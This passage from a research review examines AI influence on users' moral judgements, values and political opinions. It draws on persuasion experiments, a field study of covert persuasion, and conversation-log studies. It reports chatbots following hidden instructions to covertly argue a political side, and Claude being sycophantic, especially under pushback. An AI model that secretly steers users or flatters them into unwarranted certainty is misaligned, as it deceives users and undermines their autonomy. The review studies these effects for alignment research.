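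In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the neutral-chat ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither set had moved by the end of the five-minute chat, whereas the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved both toward leniency (*p* = 0.045) and toward strictness (*p* = 0.008). This is good evidence that the chatbot persuaded people at the time.

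The check is less reassuring about the two-week result. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as lasting persuasion, although it means the gap between the two sets of ratings was closing. A better test would be to compare the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both conditions, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

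A rough calculation suggests that about two fifths of the chatbot's immediate effect lasted, in both directions. The people who came back had given an average first rating of 6.06. If their ratings were as stable as those that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected, a first rating of 7.48 would drift to 6.06 + 0.66 × 1.42, or about 7.00, without any persuasion, a fall of 0.48 points. The actual fall was 0.67, which leaves about 0.19 for the chatbot, compared with 0.50 straight after the chat. For the low ratings, drift would account for 0.98 of the 1.48-point rise, leaving 0.50 for the chatbot, compared with 1.25 straight after the chat. These figures are approximate because the acts, scales and delays differ between the two studies, but they fit a partly faded effect better than the researchers' conclusion that the effect grew stronger.

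### Arguing from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to an AI, regardless of their earlier answers. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules, such as a rule against killing (deontology), and another to argue from consequences, favouring whatever does the most good overall (utilitarianism).

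In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned model and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without AI. The discussions averaged 49 exchanges per person.

The researchers scored the answers using process dissociation, a method that separates concern for consequences from reluctance to do harm. It uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one such pair. In the first version, a driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. Swerving would save more lives but break a rule against harming people. In the second, a group of children is standing where the old woman was, so swerving would break the rule and also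 kill more people. Psychologists call the first version incongruent and the second congruent.

The method assumes that concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, reluctance to do harm decides the answer with probability *D*. When neither does, the person accepts the harmful act. The chances of rejecting the act are then

*C* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* in congruent dilemmas, and

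*I* = (1 − *U*)*D* in incongruent ones.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives one score, and rearranging the second gives the other:

*U* = *C* − *I* and *D* = *I*/(1 − *U*).

Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of 10 incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If a talk with the consequence model led her to reject only 3 of the incongruent acts, her *U* would double to 0.6 and her *D* would fall slightly to 0.75. If a talk with the rule model led her to reject all 10 congruent acts and 7 incongruent ones, her *U* would stay at 0.3 and her *D* would rise to 1. A count of how often she accepted harm would not show whether the change was mainly in *U* or in *D*.

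Ludwig and colleagues note that *D* may reflect an emotional aversion to harming people, deliberate thought about moral rules, or both. A rise in *D* therefore doesn't establish that someone has adopted a principle.

Lyu and colleagues report both scores in standardised form, so that 0 is the average across the whole experiment.

| Score | Model | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
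|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* (reluctance to harm) | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| *D* (reluctance to harm) | Consequences | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| *U* (concern for consequences) | Rules | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| *U* (concern for consequences) | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on *D* and 0.98 on *U*, both large effects. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. Because only the decline on *D* was statistically significant, the researchers suggest that the effect on *D* fades while the effect on *U* is stable. But the declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16), and the researchers don't report a direct test of whether they differed.

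The first experiment had no neutral group, such as people who discussed the dilemmas with an AI that favoured neither approach. Random assignment makes it very likely that the models caused the gap between the groups, but we can't tell how much each model contributed. Suppose that thinking hard about 20 dilemmas raises *U* by 0.4 by itself. The consequence model, whose users' scores rose by 0.84, would then have added only 0.44, and the rule model, whose users' scores fell by 0.16, would have lowered *U* by 0.56. The gap would be the same, but the rule model's effect would be much larger than the fall in its users' scores.

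The second experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It included a group that judged the dilemmas without an AI, and users of the rule model scored 0.75 standard deviations lower on *U* than that group. But that group didn't discuss the dilemmas at all, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of slanted arguments from the effect of discussion.

The two-week result is also limited because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who had decided during the discussion that the driver shouldn't swerve could have remembered that verdict, and adding a neutral group wouldn't solve this problem. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments, but new dilemmas at the follow-up would have better tested whether people had changed how they reason or only what they thought about these cases.

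The scoring method may also miss some of the strongest effects. *D* can't be calculated when *U* is exactly 1, because the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers excluded one person from the first experiment and four from the second who had given perfectly utilitarian answers. Any of them who talked to the consequence model may have been among the people it persuaded most.

### Effects on policy views

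The second experiment also tested whether the AI's influence extended beyond the dilemmas. After judging the dilemmas with the rule model, the consequence model or no AI, 274 Americans rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they would be to vote for it. The policies included mandatory vaccination, legal prostitution and a ban on most private gun ownership.

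Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the rule model had changed these answers through *D*. All the estimates were negative, and they were statistically significant for voting on all 11 policies and for agreement with 10. The largest was −0.52 points, for agreement with a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. The consequence model had no significant effect through *U* on any policy. The researchers had expected this, because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

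Each of these indirect effects is the product of two numbers, not a difference between the groups' answers. Users of the rule model scored 0.63 higher on *D* than people who had no AI. Among people in the same group with the same *U*, each extra point of *D* went with about 0.83 points less support for the abortion policy, and 0.63 × −0.83 is −0.52. Random assignment supports only the first number as a causal effect. The second is a correlation between people, and a devout person might score high on *D* and oppose abortion without either causing the other. The estimates are consistent with moral persuasion spreading to policy views, but they don't establish it.

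The rule model's estimated effect was to lower support for policies from more than one political camp: abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists. The researchers suggest that a focus on rules makes people wary of endorsing anything that might do wrong, so they prefer to leave the law as it is. If so, an AI could seem politically neutral while making its users more reluctant to change the law. Participants answered the policy questions in the same session as the dilemmas, so we don't know whether any such effect would last.

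### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values as Schwartz defines them. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online, in which someone's own plans conflicted with the needs or wishes of others. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a different third of the PVQ-RR.

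Only the second dilemma involved an AI. Three groups of 50 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had instructions to act as a thinking partner, without advocating any value or recommending an action. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers scored personal focus as the average importance of values concerned with oneself, such as independence, achievement and power, minus the average importance of values concerned with others or with social order, such as benevolence, security and tradition. Compared with the change in the group that read the summary, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on the six-step scale with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, within the usual range for earlier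 experiments that deliberately tried to change values.

Most of the rise came from achievement and power. Participants' relative score for benevolence and universalism fell, but mainly because they gave higher ratings overall and the scoring subtracts each person's average. They did not report caring much less about other people.

After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was significant. The earlier gap had closed within the third stage, which took participants only about six minutes. However, the AI groups didn't fully return to their starting scores. They fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the reading group rose by 0.11, so the reading group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37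 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller lasting shift.

It's also unclear what caused the temporary shift. People who talked to an AI spent about four minutes longer on the second stage than people who read the summary. They may have changed their answers because of what the AI wrote or because they spent more time thinking about someone torn between a career and a partner. Rahman and colleagues link the direction of the shift to earlier findings that commercial models favour the individualistic values common in rich Western countries. But they didn't score which values the models' messages expressed. All three dilemmas also had the same underlying conflict, so other kinds of dilemmas might have produced a different shift or none.

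For alignment, the size of the value shifts matters less than their shared direction, since all three AI groups moved towards achievement and power. Averaging across many users would remove most random error, but not a shift they have in common. Users' opinions of the AI would do little to reveal this shift, because ratings of how trustworthy, likable and intelligent the model seemed did not significantly predict whose values shifted.

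The conversations also influenced open-ended answers. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own AI's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. A developer who asked people to describe their values after such a conversation would therefore collect some of the model's wording along with their own.

### Why some changes lasted longer

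The three experiments differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that AI can durably change moral judgements but not values.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What people judged at the end | Final delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Pushed ratings towards the other side of the scale | The same acts | 14–16 days | A shift, part of it probably drift |
| Lyu and colleagues | Argued from rules or consequences | The same 20 dilemmas | 14 days | More than half the gap between groups |
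| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people think, without taking sides | General values | Minutes | No detectable difference |

One difference is whether the AI is meant to persuade. An AI that argues for a position gives people reasons they can remember and reuse, whereas a thinking partner may only bring some considerations to mind for a while. The effect might have lasted if Rahman and colleagues had told their models to argue that ambition matters more than family.

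The experiments also asked different questions. In the first two, people judged the same cases they had discussed, so someone who had excused the nepotistic manager could recall her conclusion or the reason for it. In the third, someone who had spent ten minutes discussing a stranger's job offer was asked how much she resembles a person who wants to be successful. She had no earlier verdict to recall, so she may have answered from whatever was on her mind, which by the third stage was a new dilemma. If so, the value ratings returned quickly because the conversation had changed what people were thinking about, not because their values had resisted persuasion. None of the three experiments had an AI argue that a value such as honesty or security matters less than people think.

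Lyu and colleagues also had people work through 20 dilemmas, while the experiment on values used one ten-minute discussion. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral AI, ask them about the case they discussed and their general values, and repeat the questions after an hour and after two weeks.

The effects called "lasting" here were also tracked for only two weeks. Nobody followed these participants for five to ten months, by which time AI persuasion had mostly faded in the British experiments on policies.

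### Missing measures of attitude strength

None of the three experiments tested whether certainty, importance or moral conviction made people harder to persuade. Teng and colleagues measured confidence only in a pilot study with different people, which they used to choose acts that people judged with near-average confidence. This would have left out the acts people felt surest about. Their main experiment recorded participants' personality and attitudes to AI, but not how firmly they held each judgement. Lyu and colleagues leave individual differences to future research. Rahman and colleagues had participants rate the importance of ten values at the start, but used the ratings only to describe the sample and check that the groups were similar. The ratings might also have shown whether the values people considered most important changed least.

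These experiments therefore show how far the average answer moved, but not which people or values held firm. A developer could not use them to argue for or against giving extra weight to the answers people feel surest about.

Their published figures provide only indirect evidence about extremity, and none about the other dimensions. In Hong Kong, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower began 2.5 points from the middle of the scale and moved by 0.5. Those it tried to raise began 1.8 points from the middle and moved by 1.25. This may be because more extreme judgements are harder to shift, or because it is easier to convince people that an act is worse than they thought than that it is better.

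*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* provides some evidence on certainty. In the experiment, 130 people in Japan judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, they could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their answer. About a third switched sides on each dilemma (32 and 37 per cent). The experiment had no comparison group, so some might have switched anyway.

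People who were less confident at the start were more likely to switch on the first dilemma, but confidence made no significant difference on the second. On both dilemmas, people who had found the choice difficult were more likely to switch. Difficulty may therefore be worth recording alongside confidence, since someone can feel sure of an answer that was hard to reach.

Confidence was also misleading when comparing age groups. On the first dilemma, participants aged 65 or over were more confident than those under 30, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale compared with 2.9. But 39 per cent of the older group switched sides, compared with 23 per cent of the younger one. The overall age difference in switching fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), though the older group's ratings moved significantly further on this dilemma. A developer who used confidence to predict whose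 answers would last might have trusted the older group more.

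## AI influence in ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In ordinary use, people choose the topic, and they often want help with code or an email. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder for AI than being persuasive. A field experiment published in November 2026 supports this claim, at least for political opinions.

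### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and most other features of a commercial assistant. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight weeks.

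In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to raise the idea only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and in no more than a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction, but one of them (632 people) had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any topics they liked.

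| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift against the person's earlier view, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
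| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), and no effect appeared in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. However, the stealth group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which would hurt any company that tried this.

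### Why so little got through

The stealth chatbot rarely had a good moment to bring up basic income. A classifier judged that about 18 of each participant's conversations offered an opening, but the chatbot mentioned the policy in only 11 per cent of these. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never saw basic income mentioned in eight weeks.

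Missed exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even people who heard an argument barely changed their views. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard an argument because of the instruction, which is only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Missed exposure roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by a further factor of five, probably because a passing remark in a conversation about another topic is much weaker than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

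The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas a stealth remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations, although this group wasn't randomly chosen. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 overt effect lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 would remain after several months. For a company that surveys its users once a year, one overt conversation might then matter little more than eight weeks of stealth did by the final survey.

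A pilot on the same service shows that a hidden slant can shift attitudes once people are discussing the topic. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and no longer detectable by nine weeks.

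### Moderate and extreme views

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they expected most Americans' views on it to be unsettled, and they would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. Politicians rarely discuss basic income, and both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported versions of it. The stealth result mostly shows that eight weeks of hints did little to change even weak opinions, so it is a poor guide to how easily strong ones change.

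The researchers also tested whether people with more extreme views moved less. They found no such pattern for stealth persuasion, but the test had little power to detect one. The effect changed by an estimated −0.007 standard deviations for each point of distance from the middle of the scale, with a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.05. Since the average effect was only 0.034, the interval is compatible both with extremity making no difference and with the effect disappearing entirely one point further from the middle.

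The overt conversation gives a better test because its overall effect was larger. That effect was 0.078 standard deviations smaller for each point between a person's starting view and the middle of the scale (*p* = 0.046). Because the chatbot argued against everyone's view, people at the ends of the scale had the most room to move, so the limits of the scale can't explain why they moved less. But the pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had started in the middle (*p* = 0.15). They also decided on this analysis after seeing the data. At most, the result suggests that extremity offers some protection against persuasion, and extremity is only one dimension of a view's strength.

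### How often a value comes up

Conversations about any one political issue are rare. On this service, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. People in the stealth group averaged 65 conversations over the eight weeks, so at that rate fewer than 3 in 100 of them would have raised abortion.

A value such as honesty bears on many ordinary requests. Somebody might ask for help with a CV that glosses over a year out of work, an excuse for missing a wedding, or an advert for a car with a faulty gearbox. Whatever the chatbot drafts will be either more candid or less candid, so it can express a view on honesty without changing the subject.

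*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6 per cent, the user asked what they should do in their own life, most often about health, work, relationships or money. At that rate, someone who had 65 conversations would ask for such advice about four times. If these requests were spread at random, only 2 per cent of such users would never make one.

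The true share would be higher, because some people ask for advice constantly and others never do. The stealth chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and the same calculation predicts that 11 per cent of people would have missed it, but 40 per cent actually did. Still, a value relevant to most requests for advice would probably reach many more people than a single policy did.

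However, reaching people doesn't necessarily change their values. A candid draft of an awkward email is an even weaker argument for honesty than two sentences about basic income are for or against that policy, and it may change only what the user thinks about that email. Velez and colleagues point out that a company trying to steer users towards the political left or right would have to slant answers on many topics, which would give outsiders more chances to catch it. The same applies to a company trying to shift a general value such as honesty. Whether ordinary use changes values will remain an open question until someone runs a similar field experiment that measures them.

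### Value judgements in conversation logs

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to measure how often an AI makes value judgements for users, but not what happens to the users' values afterwards. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". One sign was "value judgment distortion potential", which means that a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, so its values could override the user's own. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

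A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale. It chose "none" if the AI helped the user clarify their own values, and "mild" if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion but kept the final say. It chose "moderate" if the AI had become the judge of right and wrong, for example when a user asked it whether they were a good person, and "severe" if the user systematically relied on the AI for moral judgement.

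According to Anthropic's summary of the results, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe, or about 2 per cent of conversations in total. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, these rates would imply nearly half a million moderate cases and 48,000 severe ones every day.

In the study, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. The AI most often supplied value judgements by judging someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed them.

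Ordinary use is quite unlike the persuasion experiments, in which the AI argues against a view the person already holds. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative may have no settled view, or may be hoping for a yes. In the study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised excessively, in 9 per cent of conversations overall and 25 per cent of those about relationships. It was also more sycophantic when people pushed back (18 per cent of conversations, compared with 9 per cent when they didn't). A user who argues hard for her own view may therefore end up with an AI that agrees with her. Her values would look very resistant to persuasion, but she might come away surer of them than her reasons justify. Anthropic has since trained its models to be less sycophantic, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as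 its predecessor.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. That is weak reassurance, because they could detect a case only if the user expressed regret or something similar within the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed would probably see nothing to regret. The researchers make much the same point. They also looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see a gradual change over months.

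The rates are also less exact than they look. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". An initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind. All the conversations were with Claude, and users of other companies' models might behave differently.

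People can ask an AI for a verdict without acting on it. In a donation experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to a human one, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when real money was at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI could raise donations, but their AI was trying to do so.

User ratings of these conversations may be the most worrying result in the logs for alignment. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. A developer who treated thumbs up as a record of what users value could end up training the next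 model to give more verdicts, including to people who would later regret relying on them.

It isn't clear that this happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Users seem to favour such answers, but the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

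### Who turns down AI help

How much AI influence people encounter depends on how often they ask for help, and how often they ask may be related to how strong their values are. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The participants then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set one value against another. For example, choosing between a close friend's birthday and preparing for a presentation at work set benevolence against achievement.

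The researchers based the advisers on each person's answers. For someone who ranked benevolence higher, one adviser recommended going to the party because it would show her friend that she cared. Another recommended going because it would be good for her reputation. The third appealed to benevolence but recommended staying at home so that she wouldn't overstretch herself and strain the friendship.

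Participants then imagined six new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. For each, they chose which adviser to consult and which to let act for them, or rejected all three advisers. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. Park and colleagues measured the strength of a person's values as the average gap between that person's scores on the two competing values in each dilemma.

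| Third of participants, by strength of values | Declined to consult | Declined a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5% | 16% |
| Middle | 15% | 24% |
| Strongest | 17% | 41% |

Both trends were statistically significant. Between 33 and 45 per cent of each group refused to let an adviser act on their behalf, with no clear trend.

If this pattern holds outside the experiment, weaker values will be more exposed to AI even if they're no easier to change. Suppose that using an AI's drafts for a year shifts anyone's values by 0.1 standard deviations, however strong those values are. Based on the figures in the table, 84 per cent of people in the weakest third would use the drafts, compared with 59 per cent in the strongest third. The average shift would be 0.084 standard deviations in the first group and 0.059 in the second, or about 40 per cent more for people with weak values. Strong values would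 look more resistant in a survey, but only because fewer of the people who hold them had used the drafts. Those people would lose that protection if, say, their employers required them to use AI.

The results are tentative because the study was small, the analysis was exploratory and the choices were hypothetical. People could choose only among three advisers they had already seen, two of which had argued against either their main value or the decision it favoured. Those with strong priorities may have disliked these particular advisers rather than AI help in general. A large gap between two values also isn't the same as certainty or moral conviction, since someone may rank benevolence far above achievement without ever having thought about why.

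Velez and colleagues point out that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Self-selection could therefore expose strong political opinions to more AI arguments than weak ones, though it might do the reverse for personal values.

When participants had to pick an adviser to ask about a dilemma, they most often chose the one that appealed to their main value but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent of choices, compared with 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both). The researchers inferred the "opposite" decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with it. But people may be willing to listen to an AI that appeals to their values, even when it recommends something those values would normally count against. The preference disappeared when participants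 chose advisers for the new tasks.

### Developers' rules on steering users

OpenAI publishes rules on AI influence in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An earlier version told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", in the words of OpenAI's announcement. In October 2026, the company revised the document around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

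Under OpenAI's new rules, models should still be objective by default. Users and outside developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user would like it, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. In its equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its models for honest guidance that preserves the user's autonomy. It has begun to report how well they comply.

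These rules are clearer about an AI that has an agenda than about a user who asks for a verdict. If someone asks whether she was wrong to lie to her sister, a straight answer gives her a value judgement, but refusing may be unhelpful and a little insulting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

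A default of objectivity also does little to prevent a slant that somebody has asked for. The stealth experiment added a paragraph of hidden instructions to other companies' models, and the models mostly followed them. In tests, Claude Sonnet 5 argued the side it was given in 53 of 60 openings and DeepSeek V3.2 in 45 of 60. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect such a slant by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political. Auditing for a slant on honesty would be harder, because the evidence would be spread thinly across CVs, excuses and adverts that never mention honesty.

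## Studies that elicit values for AI systems

Developers can ask people about their values instead of inferring them from ordinary conversations. Researchers who have done this find that many answers change even when nobody has argued against them, and that an AI interviewer can influence the answers it collects.

### Kidney choices that change between sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two invented patients should get a kidney when only one was available. AI already supports kidney exchanges, and developers could use choices like these to align it with public opinion. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session,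 and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

The researchers define response stability as the share of times a person gives their usual answer to a repeated pair. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks Patient A eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. If a person departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers to the same pair will differ about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). At 6 per cent, they will differ about 11 per cent of the time. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23 per cent of people switched sides within minutes, which is in the middle of this range.

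People changed their answers more on hard cases. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Answers were also less stable when people's other choices implied that they saw a pair as nearly tied, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. This is awkward for developers because AI systems need human guidance most on hard cases.

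### Separating noise from a change of mind

A person may change her answer because she is wavering over a close call or because her priorities have changed. To distinguish the two, Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated

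model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7.

The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of the person's priorities | People | What happened over the sessions |
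|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their relative importance |

People in the third group seem to waver despite having settled priorities. The fourth group is harder to interpret. A model based on 60 choices is imprecise, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person's priorities haven't changed, and careless answers will make them differ more. The two kinds of stability correlated at 0.65, which suggests that they partly measure the same thing. Models differed more when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of real change because noise alone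 shouldn't build up over time, but the trend was slight (a correlation of −0.12).

People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired of reading about eight features 60 times. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. They also argue that choices alone can't show which occurred, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

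### Training on unstable answers

Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained several models on the kidney choices and compared error rates between people who were unstable on both measures and people who were stable on both. The unstable group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when a single language model learned from everyone.

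Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone picks Patient A 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of that person will mispredict about one answer in five. More worryingly, when the researchers trained models of the unstable group on one session and tested them on later ones, errors increased significantly in three of four tests. These people's recorded preferences can begin to go out of date within days.

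Ordinary training data has similar problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same chatbot answer more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as nonattitudes, in Converse's sense, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Constructed preferences were more common when the subject involved values. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified the cases largely by the content of the exchange, so the exact split is a judgement call.

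Discarding inconsistent raters can change the alignment target. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Consistent raters may have better judgement, but someone who marks nearly everything as extremely harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve the trained model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't use these traits to recruit more reliable raters.

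### Why strong preferences can make a model fragile

Developers could instead keep only the clearest preferences. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" choices to test their models. This makes sense for choosing test questions, but strong preferences cause a different problem when a model has to infer unstated preferences.

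Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed the Bradley-Terry model, which developers often use to learn from comparisons. The model gives each option a score *s*, and the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

The odds of preferring A to C therefore equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C.

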